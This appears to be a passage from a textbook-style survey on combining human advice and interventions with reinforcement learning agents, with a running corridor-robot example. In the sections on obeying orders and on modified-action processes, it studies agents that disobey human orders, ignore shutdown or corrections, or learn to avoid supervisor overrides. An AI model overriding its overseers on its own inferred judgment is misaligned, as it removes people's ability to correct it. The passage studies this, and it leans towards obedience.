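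The comparison favored Advise in two ways. Advise received the teacher's true consistency in every condition, while the other methods kept the settings that worked best with a perfect teacher. The researchers also subtracted 10 points from all but one of the equally good actions in any state that had several, so that the games fit the assumption of a single best action.

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) showed that real people don't keep to that assumption. In the study, 26 volunteers watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man stood still after each move, which gave people time to judge it. A learning agent then played 1,000 games using the recorded labels and the product rule, with C set to 0.7. This time the researchers used the formula that treats each action separately.

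On one board, the agent averaged 426 points without a teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with the volunteers' labels. On the other, the averages were 354, 372 and 413. The researchers had expected the simulated teacher to do better. It marked every departure from one winning strategy as bad, including moves that belonged to other winning strategies, whereas people accepted several ways of winning. The result therefore shows the limits of simulated teachers as much as the value of human ones.

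The volunteers gave no label about 30% of the time. Treating silence as "good" improved the agent's scores, even when the researchers had told volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. But the moves in the videos were better than random ones, and labelling all of them "good" also worked better than labelling all of them "bad". So the benefit may come from the quality of the moves in the videos rather than from what people mean by silence.

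Cederborg and colleagues also point to a weakness in the formula, which treats repeated labels as independent evidence. A person who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again. Three labels from one supervisor in the corridor may provide little more evidence than one, in which case 0.96 is too high.

### Changing the choice or changing the learning

Human input can also go into the learning itself, through the reward or the stored action values. In 2010, Knox and Stone compared these options with action biasing and control sharing. Their agents learned Mountain Car with a version of Sarsa, losing a point for every step until the car got out of the valley. They chose two models of a trainer's ratings, a typical one and the best, from those of 19 people who had earlier trained agents with ratings alone. Each agent learned for 500 episodes with one of the models.

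| Where the predicted rating enters | Result |
|---|---|
| Added to the action values at the moment of choice (action biasing) | Most reward over the whole run |
| Picks the action some of the time (control sharing) | Second |
| Added to the reward | Better than no trainer |
| Added to the action values everywhere, including in updates | Better than no trainer in most conditions |
| Sets the initial action values | Small, inconsistent gain |
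| Extra reward for moving to states with better-rated actions | Little effect |
| Adds the option "do what the trainer prefers" | Helped with the best model, hurt with the typical one |
| Gives the learner the rating as an extra input | Worse than no trainer |

With the best trainer's model, only action biasing and control sharing earned more reward over the whole run than an agent that only followed the model.

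These results depended on the agent's initial estimates. Designers often set initial action values too high to encourage exploration, because each action the agent tries then turns out worse than estimated and the agent moves on to another. This works badly with human guidance. Suppose both routes at S start with a value of 20. If the supervisor steers the robot onto the long route, that route's estimate falls towards 6, while the untried short route stays at 20 and looks increasingly better by comparison. Knox and Stone got better results with low initial values, where following good advice raises the estimates of the advised actions.

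In 2012 Knox and Stone repeated the comparison with the four most successful methods and added a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. They also tried a range of values for β. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, and neither was clearly better than the other. Adding ratings to the reward made no significant difference to performance on the pole task. Adding them to the action values everywhere, which affects both the choice of action and the learning update, gave intermediate results. Knox and Stone concluded that human input should guide the choice of action but not change the learning update. The evidence covers two small tasks and one learning algorithm, but there is good reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

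If a bonus enters the learned values, it also raises the values of earlier actions, and the agent can learn to collect it repeatedly. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from the video game Kangaroo. The advice was to go up whenever the agent is on a ladder, and the researchers applied it by raising the action value of "up" there. The agent learned to climb down so that it could climb up again, and got stuck in a loop. Griffith and colleagues found similar loops in Frogger when they added labels to the reward. Under action biasing, the bonus for "up" would never have entered the stored values, so it would not have made climbing down look valuable.

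### Letting the human's influence fade

Permanent human influence, even if it affects only the choice of action, can hold an agent back once the agent knows more than its trainer. In their first experiments, Knox and Stone multiplied the action-biasing weight and the control-sharing probability by 0.98 after each episode, which halves both in about 34 episodes.

A fixed schedule for β doesn't work if the trainer can step in at any time. Advice first given in the fortieth episode would start out weak, and the model would influence the agent's actions even in states nobody had taught. In 2012, Knox and Stone therefore made β depend on how recently the trainer had been active in similar states.

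Their system covers the range of possible states with overlapping patches. Each patch has a trace, e, between 0 and 1, and the current state activates nearby patches to different degrees, f. While the trainer is teaching, the traces of active patches grow. Otherwise all traces shrink by a constant factor at every step:

during training: e ← min(1, e + 0.2 × f)

at other times: e ← decay × e

The human's influence is then a constant, c, times the average trace of the active patches, weighted by how active they are:

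β = c × (sum of e × f) / (sum of f)

Suppose the current state activates one patch at 0.8 and another at 0.2, and their traces are 0.9 and 0.1. The weighted average of the traces is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. With control sharing and c = 1, the agent follows the human-preferred action 74% of the time. If the trainer then stops and the decay factor is 0.99, the probability in the same state falls to 27% after 100 steps. In a part of the valley where the trainer never taught, it is close to 0 throughout.

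Knox and Stone tested this with one of themselves as the trainer, who began either at the start or after 20 to 25 episodes of ordinary learning. Both action biasing and control sharing beat the agent without a trainer in every condition, and even the smallest gain on the pole task almost doubled the reward. Each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance. They also warn that control sharing makes an agent harder to teach, because it switches abruptly between two ways of behaving and the trainer can't easily tell what to comment on.

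Later work makes a more formal argument for fading out advice. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping, which applies advice only when the agent chooses an action and gradually reduces its influence to zero. Under the method's conditions, the agent learns an optimal policy even if the advice was misleading.

"Optimal" here means optimal according to the reward, which in the corridor example doesn't include damage to the floor. If the supervisor's influence fades to zero and nobody blocks the doorway, the robot will eventually take the short route across the varnish, however good the advice was. Fading protects the agent from advice that is worse than what it can learn from the reward, but it also discards anything the human knows that the reward omits.

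### Deep networks

The product rule is harder to apply to large problems, partly because of the learning algorithm. Q-learning can learn from actions chosen in any way. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more probable if high total reward followed them, and they calculate this adjustment correctly only if the agent drew its actions from that policy. A human who changes the action breaks this condition. *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2018) reports that even PPO, a more robust policy gradient method, failed to learn when the slightest amount of outside instruction overrode its actions.

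Directed Policy Gradient solves this by moving the multiplication inside the neural network that represents the policy. The network receives the state and the human's distribution, multiplies that distribution by its own action probabilities, and outputs the result. The system draws the action from this combined distribution, which is also the one the algorithm adjusts. Without advice, the human's distribution gives every action equal probability and has no effect.

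A confident agent can ignore advice under this rule. Suppose a human recommends the worse of two actions with probability 0.99. If the agent always takes the better one, the worse one still has probability 0 × 0.99 = 0. If the agent explores the worse action 0.1% of the time, the advice raises that to about 9%. If it explores the worse action 5% of the time, the advice raises that to about 84%. Plisnier and colleagues present this as protection against bad advice, but a robot that had become certain of the short route would also ignore the supervisor's good advice to take the long one.

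They tested the method on a grid of 29 × 27 cells divided into five rooms with narrow doors. A simulated adviser told the agent which door to go to on about 5% of its choices, roughly 1,000 times in 1,000 episodes. From early on, this agent earned much more reward than an agent without help. Another agent was penalised 5 points for wrong choices, as often as the first agent received advice. It showed no gain early on and only a slight one towards the end.

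In a second test, 700 pieces of advice, one for each decision until they ran out, eventually led to a marginally better policy than 10,000 punishments. It is unclear how much the advice contributed. When advice allows only one action, that action has a combined probability of 1 whatever the agent's own policy is, so the agent learns nothing from that step. In this test, the agent had a choice of actions, and so could learn, only after the advice ended.

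The other difficulty is that a robot with sensors rarely returns to exactly the same state, so Advise would have almost no labels to count for any one state. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz train a neural network to predict the probability that each action is optimal in any given state. Their method, Deep Policy Shaping, uses these predictions instead of the counts in the product rule.

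The consistency C goes into the network's training. If the network gives an action a probability y of being optimal, it expects the label "right" with probability:

Pr("right") = y × C + (1 − y) × (1 − C)

Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the labels it received. Suppose y is 0.9 and the human says "wrong". If labels were always correct (C = 1), that label would have a probability of 0.1 and lead to a large correction. With C = 0.8, its probability is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and the correction is smaller because the human may have made a mistake.

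The network can still learn the human's errors, so Wei and colleagues confine its predictions to a band around 0.5 that narrows over time. Once the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, for example, the human's input can change the odds between two actions by a factor of at most 1.5. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl, 2017) gets a similar effect by gradually flattening the human's distribution, which here comes from a model trained on written descriptions of good moves.

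Wei and colleagues tested Deep Policy Shaping on a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target. The labels came from an agent trained earlier, and the researchers deliberately reversed some of them. They compared the method with DQN-TAMER, a deep-network version of one of Knox and Stone's combinations. With the best settings for each, Deep Policy Shaping earned 14.2% more reward than DQN-TAMER when 75% of the labels were correct, but there was no significant difference when 100% or 60% were correct.

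The results with randomly chosen settings may matter more, because few people would repeat hours of labelling to tune a program. Over 100 random settings, Deep Policy Shaping did significantly better than DQN-TAMER with perfect labels. When 60% of the labels were correct, DQN-TAMER did significantly worse than an agent with no labels, while Deep Policy Shaping did about as well as that agent. As in the tests of Advise, Deep Policy Shaping was given the true value of C, which someone has to estimate in practice.

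### Continuous actions and the danger of averaging

Deep Policy Shaping handles continuous states, but its arm still chose among five actions. A steering wheel can take any angle, and with continuous commands it is tempting to average. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, calls linear blending the standard method in shared control of robots, including powered wheelchairs:

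command = K × human's command + (1 − K) × agent's command

Linear blending averages the human's command and the agent's into a new command that neither chose. This is impossible with discrete actions. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) gives the example of "up" and "right", which have no average among the available commands. The formula for shared control mixes the probabilities of actions instead, which is always possible.

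Averaging does little harm when the two commands are close, as in HandITL's copilot mode, but it can be disastrous when they are both good but far apart. In the earlier example of the car and the tree, suppose the human's command would take the car 1.5 metres to the left of the trunk, the agent's would take it 1.5 metres to the right, and the car will hit the tree if its path comes within 1 metre. With equal weights, the car drives straight into the trunk. If the human has a weight of 0.7, the path is 0.6 metres to the left of the trunk, and the car still crashes. The same happens at every weight between 1/6 and 5/6, so the car is safe only if one side has almost complete control, which leaves little reason to blend the commands.

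The product rule doesn't automatically solve this. With continuous actions, each side's distribution is a curve over all possible commands, often a bell curve. Trautman shows that multiplying two bell curves gives another bell curve, centred on a weighted average of the two peaks. If the human's curve peaks on the left and the agent's on the right, and both are equally wide, the most probable path leads into the tree again.

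Keeping the agent's alternatives helps. An agent that knows it can pass the tree on either side should have a curve with two peaks and a gap at the tree. Suppose it gives the right side 60% and the left side 40%, and each peak has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The human's curve peaks on the left, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Multiplying the two curves puts about 98% of the probability on the left side and almost none on the tree. The human's action therefore determines the side, while the agent's narrow peak keeps the path precise.

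Trautman's full proposal is to find the most probable combination of the human's path, the robot's path and the movements of everyone nearby. He proves that averaging is generally worse than this whenever the probability distribution over either the human's or the robot's path has more than one peak. But the proof takes the probability models as given, and the 2015 paper contains no experiments.

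A simpler fix, which keeps averaging but ignores any human command that looks unsafe, could reject a good command. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) gives the example of a robot facing a crowd waiting for a lift. Its operator hears the lift arriving, knows the crowd is about to clear and steers straight ahead. The safeguard detects people in the way and discards the command, so the robot swerves to the side and gets caught among the people moving towards the doors.

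Recent systems face the same problem with large pretrained robot policies, which often have several ways of doing a task. *Assistron* (2026) compared averaging with a method that accounts for the policy's whole distribution, but only on one task, putting a grape in a drawer. Averaging could become ineffective when the policy's alternatives conflicted with the user's command, and the other method helped more consistently. *SAPS* (2026) includes three options: a full takeover, an equal average, and an average whose weights change with how closely the user's and the policy's commands agree.

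*BlenDAgger* (2026) takes a weighted average of the human's and the policy's commands whenever the human steps in. Setting the policy's weight to 0 gives the human full control. The method then trains the policy on the blended command, which neither the human nor the agent proposed.

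## How far to trust the human's action

Any rule for combining the human's and the agent's actions needs some measure of how reliable the human is. Advise and Deep Policy Shaping used the true reliability in their tests, but a real supervisor's reliability is unknown and may vary from state to state.

### How people intervene

Teegavarapu and colleagues studied eight people with experience controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three object-handling tasks. They watched the arm from two camera angles and could take over at any time with a 3D mouse. People were in control for roughly 40,000 of the about 200,000 steps in the 24 training runs.

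To judge the actions, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and estimated its action values. The only reward came on completing the task, so an action that leads to completion in n steps has a value of about γⁿ. The values therefore show roughly how many steps remain, and the researchers scored each action by how much it delays completion:

score = steps to completion after this action / steps to completion after the best action

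With γ = 0.99, if the best action in a state has a value of 0.82 (about 20 steps to go) and the person's action has a value of 0.67 (about 40 steps to go), the score is 2.

Corrections averaged a score of 3.16, compared with 1.91 for people's demonstrations and 1, by construction, for the reference policy. Of the takeovers, 83.0% made slower progress than the reference policy would have, including 30.1% that left the robot further from completion than when they began.

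These averages may make the corrections look worse than they were. The ratio is very sensitive near the end of a task, where an action that wastes four steps with two remaining scores 3, and the reference values are only estimates. Comparing the person with the robot is more useful for deciding whom to trust than comparing the person with an ideal. The person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. The least accurate participant therefore did little better than chance, despite choosing when to step in.

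People seemed to take over when the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps, rather than in response to a single bad action. Compared with the best available action, the robot's action was about as good when people took over as at other times. This pattern may partly reflect the participants' instructions, which were to intervene when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress. Stalled progress was also only a modest guide to individual takeovers. Predictions based on it were correct 17.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for predictions based on bad actions.

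*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) instead assumes that people intervene when their own action seems better than what they expect the robot to do by a large enough margin, which depends on how much effort it takes to step in. When a robot is moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop, people are more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. The two accounts would be compatible if a stall made people expect less of the robot, but in *MILE* those expectations depend only on the current state. If people do react to stalls, a takeover is weak evidence that the robot's last action was wrong.

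People also often chose a different solution from the one the robot finally learned, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. In the same states, the finished policy's actions had higher values than the people's, although both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. A supervisor can't see the robot's whole policy, so a sensible correction may interrupt a plan that would have worked.

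### Who should prevail in a disagreement

Suppose there are two actions and only one is right. The human picks the right one 80% of the time and the agent 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

human right, agent wrong: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

human wrong, agent right: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14

The human is right in 0.24 / 0.38 = 63% of disagreements and should prevail. If further training makes the agent right 90% of the time, the two products become 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The human is then right in only 31% of disagreements, so the agent should prevail even though the human is as good as before. The product rule gives the same figures if the agent's probabilities match how often it is right.

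With more than two actions, the human and the agent can disagree and both be wrong. If there are four actions and each side's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the 80%-accurate human is right in 57% of disagreements and the 70%-accurate agent in 33%. Both are wrong in the other 10%.

An agent that doesn't know how good its adviser is could ignore some of the advice. In the simulations in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), agents that followed only 25% of the advice did much better when the advice was often wrong. The quality of advice affected learning much more than its frequency did. But an agent that ignores most advice everywhere loses most of the benefit of good advice.

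Knowing only the overall accuracies doesn't help the pair much either. If the pair always follows the 80% human over the 70% agent when they disagree, it makes the right choice 80% of the time, no more often than the human alone. The pair can do better if the agent knows where the human is reliable. Suppose the human is right 95% of the time in four-fifths of the states and 20% of the time in the rest, which still averages 80%. If the agent follows the human in the first group and itself in the second, the pair is right 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 90% of the time. If the agent instead did the opposite of the human's suggestion in the second group, this would rise to 92%.

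The calculation also depends on the human's and the agent's errors being independent. An agent that has learned from someone's corrections may share that person's blind spots, or a confusing junction may mislead both. The table keeps the accuracies at 80% and 70% and changes only how often the errors coincide.

| Errors | How often they disagree | Human right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
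|---|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| Independent | 38% | 63% | 90% |
| Agent wrong whenever the human is | 10% | 100% | 78% |

The human's action should be chosen in all three cases, because in a two-way choice whoever is more accurate overall is also right in more of the disagreements, however the errors overlap. But the overlap greatly affects how confident that choice should be. When the agent shares all the human's errors, the human is right whenever they disagree, so the agent should always give way, and a rule that gives it 37% of the weight in disagreements makes needless mistakes.

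Agreement is the more dangerous case. If the human and the agent favour the same action, the product rule gives it a 90% chance of being right. When they share errors, the true chance is 78%, slightly below the 80% for the human alone. A system that treats agreement as confirmation will be overconfident in states where neither the human nor the agent knows what to do.

### Building trust state by state

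People's accuracy varies between states, as Bignold and colleagues found in the middle of the Mountain Car valley. Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, therefore designed LUNAA, a method that estimates how far to trust each suggested action in each state. It uses the consistency of past advice, how well the advice turned out in hindsight, and signs that the person hesitated when giving it.

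Here consistency means how often the person repeats the same advice, not the assumed probability C that it is right. The system stores up to ten recent suggestions for each state and calculates:

repetition = max(0, (share of suggestions naming this action − 0.5) / 0.5)

If eight of the last ten suggestions were "left", "left" scores (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. An action suggested half the time or less scores 0. A person's only suggestion in a state scores 1, so this measure can't detect a mistake in the first suggestion.

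For hindsight, the system records the highest total reward from any episode in which the person gave a particular piece of advice. It then places this figure on a scale between the lowest and highest such figures for all advice:

hindsight = (best total for this advice − lowest best total) / (highest best total − lowest best total)

If the best totals range from −100 to 100 and the best for this advice is 60, the score is 0.8. The idea comes from *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Schaertl Short and Thomaz), which uses reward to decide whether to keep, discard or reverse a person's ratings.

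The behavioural score is based on how long the person takes to answer and how much their face moves. Quick answers and still faces count as signs of certainty. Unlike the other measures, this one can give a reason to doubt even the first piece of advice.

Trust is the lowest of the three scores. If they are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, trust is 0.6. The agent then decides whether to reject the advice:

Pr(reject) = max(1 − trust, self-confidence)

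Self-confidence is the same in every state and rises with the number of episodes, on a schedule the designer sets. The agent rejects this advice 40% of the time when self-confidence is 0.3 and 70% of the time when it reaches 0.7. The 70% rate would be the same even if trust were perfect.

Scherf and colleagues first tested LUNAA in a small grid with a goal and fires. A simulated adviser was right everywhere except in one square. When the wrong advice there varied at random, repetition and hindsight were enough for LUNAA to learn faster than both an agent without advice and one that used only rising self-confidence. When the adviser always gave the same wrong direction, repetition didn't help. LUNAA did no better than the agent with rising self-confidence, and both learned more slowly than the agent without advice.

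Adding simulated signs of hesitation solved this, as long as they were fairly accurate. LUNAA tolerated signals that made half of the correct advice look uncertain, but when they made half of the wrong advice look confident, it learned more slowly than an agent without advice.

The researchers then asked 28 people to advise a real robot sorting objects into boxes. The correct box depended on weight, which the robot could sense but the people couldn't. The objects were blue or orange and the boxes had matching labels, so people suggested sorting by colour. Their advice about going to an object and grasping it was much better than their advice about where to put it. Using recordings of this advice, LUNAA with repetition and hindsight learned faster than rising self-confidence or learning without advice.

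The behavioural evidence was less convincing. When people received no feedback about the sorting, they gave their often wrong advice about boxes slightly faster than their other advice, with median times of 1.60 and 1.81 seconds. In another task, people knew that weight mattered but had to guess how heavy some unfamiliar objects were. They took a median of 2.56 seconds to give advice about unfamiliar objects and 1.17 seconds for familiar ones, but the resulting certainty score fell only from 1.0 to 0.83, which on its own would make the agent reject about one suggestion in six. Facial movement did not clearly separate certain from uncertain advice, and the researchers had to exclude seven bearded participants because the software couldn't read their faces well.

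Hindsight has a different limitation, because it scores advice by the reward. Suppose the supervisor in the corridor example has advised the robot to take the long route at the start and to turn back at the doorway, and the robot has done both. The best totals are 6 for "long" and 0 for "back", so "back" gets a hindsight score of 0 and therefore a trust of 0. The robot then rejects that advice, even though the supervisor is right about the varnish.

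### Obeying orders or inferring wishes

If the reward leaves out something people care about, the agent could try to learn it from their orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot that does this can serve its owner better than one that simply obeys.

In their model, the human knows what they want and the robot doesn't. At each step the human orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The human chooses orders as a softmax agent chooses actions, with a number β that sets how noisy the choices are:

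Pr(order a) ∝ exp(Q(a) / β)

Here Q(a) is the action's true value to the human. The human always orders the best action as β approaches 0, and orders at random when β is very large.

Suppose a passenger in a self-driving car values the bridge at 1 and the tunnel at 0. With β = 1, the passenger orders the bridge 73% of the time and the tunnel 27%. An obedient car follows every order. A car that infers the passenger's preference from many trips can take the bridge every time, which is worth 0.27 more per trip on average. Milli and colleagues call this gain the autonomy advantage.

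In this model, a robot that makes the best use of its evidence provably never has a negative advantage. Such a robot is completely obedient only if the human never makes mistakes. As it learns, it comes to follow an order only when the order is the best action. In simulations with ten actions, robots gained more from disobedience in the long run when the human was noisier, but they took longer to reach that gain because the orders were poorer evidence.

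The proofs cover a simplified setting in which the robot's action doesn't affect the next situation, and they assume that the robot's model of people is correct. Milli and colleagues also test incorrect models. A robot whose model includes features that people don't care about obeys more than it should, but still does better than one that always obeys. If the model leaves out features that people do care about, the robot obeys too little and can do worse than if it had always obeyed.

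This could happen in the corridor if the robot assumes that people care only about getting deliveries done. The supervisor usually gives orders that complete a delivery, but at the doorway orders the robot to turn back. The robot can explain that order only as a mistake, so it ignores the order and crosses the varnish. If the robot's model also allowed for people caring about the floor, all the orders would make sense.

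Milli and colleagues suggest a way to check whether the robot's model is missing features. The robot first obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their simulation. For each order separately, it infers the wishes that would best explain the order, then checks whether the order would be the best action given those wishes. With an adequate model, orders should nearly always pass this check. If they often fail, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulation, this helped when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

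The check can miss mistakes that people make consistently. The people in Scherf and colleagues' experiment kept sorting by colour because they had misunderstood the task. A robot inferring their wishes would conclude that they wanted objects sorted by colour, so their orders would easily pass the check. The case for disobedience depends on people's mistakes varying randomly around what they want.

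*Human irrationality* (2021) compares correct models of several kinds of irrational behaviour with the standard assumption that people are noisy but otherwise rational. Using the wrong model did much more harm than the irrationality itself. For example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead may head for a small nearby reward, and a robot using the standard assumption may wrongly infer that they don't much value a larger one further away.

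The robot may also be wrong about which options the person had in mind. A passenger who tells the car to take the bridge may not know that the tunnel has reopened, but the car may infer that they dislike the tunnel. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that, in the most extreme case, such a mistake can push the robot's estimate towards the opposite of what the person wants.

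*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) applies the same concern to shutdown orders. It extends Milli and colleagues' model to systems whose reward function may contain errors that learning about the human's preferences can't correct, and re-examines how far those systems would still accept human control.

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward if someone chooses the biases to do the most damage. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the human, so better models of people would reliably help. Milli and colleagues are more cautious. They advise that in the long term robots should decide when to follow orders, but in the meantime they should err on the side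 of obedience. That seems right for the corridor robot, which can't detect what its model leaves out.

### When the human sees what the agent cannot

In the sorting experiment, only the robot could sense the weight. Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, examine the opposite case, in which the human's choice depends on something hidden from the agent. They show that such a choice can be valuable even if it is usually wrong.

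In their example, a physician repeatedly decides whether to give a patient a drug. The physician knows the patient's corticosteroid level, mood and wealth, but for privacy reasons an automated agent sees only the level. The table gives the probability that a patient with a low level is healthy after each choice. The four combinations of mood and wealth are equally common.

| Mood and wealth | No drug | Drug | Physician's choice |
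|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, wealthy | 0.2 | 0.9 | No drug |
| Positive, poor | 0.9 | 0.2 | Drug |
| Negative, wealthy | 0.8 | 0.3 | Drug |
| Negative, poor | 0.3 | 0.8 | No drug |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.55 | |

The physician makes the worse choice in every row, and the patient is healthy only 25% of the time. An agent that sees only the corticosteroid level finds that each action works 55% of the time, so it can do no better than choosing at random. When the physician chooses "no drug", the patient is in either the first or the last row, where the drug works 85% of the time on average. When the physician chooses the drug, leaving it out works 85% of the time, so the agent should always do the opposite of what the physician intends.

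An agent that ignores the physician tries the drug without regard to mood or wealth, so its results average over all four rows. More trials would make its estimate of 0.55 more precise, but still wouldn't let it tell the rows apart. Forney and Bareinboim (2018), in *Counterfactual Randomization*, point out that randomised medical trials have the same weakness. Randomisation stops hidden factors from biasing the average effect of a treatment, but it also discards what a clinician's choice would have revealed about those factors.

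Zhang and Bareinboim solve this by making the physician's intended action part of the state. "Low corticosteroid" becomes two states, depending on whether the physician wants to give the drug. Standard reinforcement learning can then find the best action in each. This works in the example because mood and wealth are drawn afresh at each visit. When hidden factors persist, the agent may also need to consider past choices.

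In simulations of the full example, which also includes high corticosteroid levels, patients were healthy at about 79% of visits with this method. The figures were about 50% for an agent that ignored the physician, 49% for random treatment and 19% for the physician alone. The extra states slowed learning at first. The agent needed about 25 episodes to settle on a good policy, or two if it started with 5,000 records of the physician's past decisions and their results.

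This example is deliberately extreme, since few physicians would be wrong every time. But it shows that whether the agent should copy the human's action is a separate question from whether it can learn from that action, and a single trust score combines the two. Under LUNAA, low trust makes the agent more likely to ignore the advice and act on its own estimates. An agent that did this here would discard its only evidence about the patient's mood and wealth.

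Zhang and Bareinboim also prove when the agent can do without the human. If the human's decisions depend only on things the agent can observe, the best policy that ignores the human does as well as the best one that uses the human's input. If they depend on something hidden from the agent, it may still need the human after it has learned everything it can about the task. More training can't remove this dependence, but giving the agent access to the hidden information could.

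The person doesn't have to be available all the time, however. Zhang and Bareinboim calculated the best policy for an agent that could consult the physician only part of the time. A limit of 10% gave about 11% of the possible gain over never consulting the physician, a limit of 50% gave about 46%, and a limit of 90% gave about 88%. The gain in this example was roughly proportional to the time allowed, so a little advice at a few crucial moments could not have captured most of it.

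The system may advise the human instead of replacing them. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet describe a method that uses the treatments clinicians intend to give to work out when clinicians should override an algorithm's recommendation and when they should follow it regardless of their own assessment. If there are no hidden factors, the method gives the same recommendations as the conventional method.

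All this works only if the human's choices keep the same relationship to the hidden facts. A physician who noticed that the system always did the opposite of what they asked might start asking for the opposite of what they wanted. The system would then give the wrong treatment every time until it had learned the new pattern.

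## When the executed action is not the one the agent chose

When a supervisor replaces the agent's action, the agent could treat the step as evidence only about the supervisor's action and leave the value of its own proposal unchanged. Or it could count the step against the proposal, because the proposal led to an override. Learning algorithms differ on this, often without their designers having considered the choice, and the difference affects what the agent does when the supervisor leaves.

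### The policy held and the policy carried out

Langlois and Everitt study the problem with a modified-action Markov decision process. This is an ordinary Markov decision process with one addition, a function P_A that turns the agent's policy into the probabilities of the executed actions:

Pr(a is executed in state s) = P_A(a | π, s)

Here π is the agent's own policy, called the virtual policy. The probabilities that P_A returns form the empirical policy, which is the one carried out. If nobody intervenes, the two are identical. In the corridor example, a robot that always proposes "cross" at the doorway has a virtual policy of "cross" with probability 1, but its empirical policy there is "cross" with probability 0.1 and "back" with probability 0.9.

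In an ordinary decision process, an algorithm can search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, or it can learn action values and act on them. Both approaches aim at an optimal policy, but Langlois and Everitt prove that they can lead to different policies when executed actions can differ from proposed ones. For algorithms that learn action values, the outcome depends on which next action the update uses. Q-learning uses the best available action, while Sarsa uses the one the agent takes next, which is ambiguous when someone may override it. "Virtual" Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, and "empirical" Sarsa uses the action carried out. The two are identical without overrides, so a programmer could implement either one without noticing the choice.

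### The corridor under each algorithm

Suppose the system stores the executed action at every step, and the robot explores so rarely that exploration hardly affects the averages. At the doorway, all the algorithms that learn action values then arrive at 10 for "cross" and 0 for "back". The supervisor makes crossings rarer, but each crossing still brings 10.

The algorithms differ at the start, where the robot values the short route by what comes next:

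| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Value of "short" | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one, "cross" | 10 | Short |
| Virtual Sarsa | The one the robot would propose, "cross" | 10 | Short |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one carried out, usually "back" | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | Long |

With Q-learning, the robot keeps trying to cross the doorway and has to turn back nine times in ten. Its average reward is 1, while the long route would bring 6, and further training does not change this. When the supervisor leaves, the robot crosses every time. Virtual Sarsa produces the same behaviour. Langlois and Everitt prove that, whatever rule the supervisor follows, both algorithms converge on the policy that would be optimal without interventions, as long as every action is still carried out often enough in every state.

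A robot trained with Empirical Sarsa takes the long route but has not learned that crossing is wrong. It still values "cross" at 10, so it will try to cross if it reaches the doorway while exploring. The algorithm accounts for overrides later in the task but not for an override of the action it is choosing now. The robot keeps taking the long route if training stops before the supervisor leaves. If training continues after the supervisor leaves, each exploratory visit to the doorway ends in a crossing, and the value of "short" rises from 1 towards 10. With a learning rate of 0.2, four such visits take it past 6 and the robot switches to the short route.

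Direct reward maximisation compares the total rewards of whole policies, without needing action values. The long route earns 6, taking the short route and trying to cross earns 1, and taking the short route and turning back earns 0, so it also chooses the long route. It differs from empirical Sarsa when the supervisor's decision depends on the agent's policy as well as on the state. Empirical Sarsa can only steer the agent towards states where overrides reduce its reward less often, whereas direct reward maximisation can also change what the agent proposes so that the supervisor has less reason to step in. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa give the agent no incentive to do either.

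Empirical Sarsa may also never settle on a policy. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which the supervisor replaces one action with a bad one, but only when the agent chooses that action with probability 1. While the probability is below 1, the action looks best, so its probability rises towards 1. Once it reaches 1, the supervisor starts replacing the action, and another action looks better. This case has no stable solution. Langlois and Everitt prove that empirical Sarsa converges if one exists.

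### Storing the proposed action instead

All these results assume that the system stores the executed action. Suppose the robot proposes to cross, the supervisor turns it back, and the learning rate is 0.2. The system could store either of two steps:

| Stored action | Reward | Immediate effect | Value of "short" after many visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "back" (executed) | 0 | "back" stays at 0 | 10 |
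| "cross" (proposed) | 0 | "cross" falls from 10 to 8 | 1 |

If the system stores proposed actions, nine in ten entries for "cross" have a reward of 0 and the rest have a reward of 10, so the value of "cross" settles at about 1. Q-learning then gives "short" the same value and sends the robot the long way round. Only the action label in the stored entries differs from the previous case.

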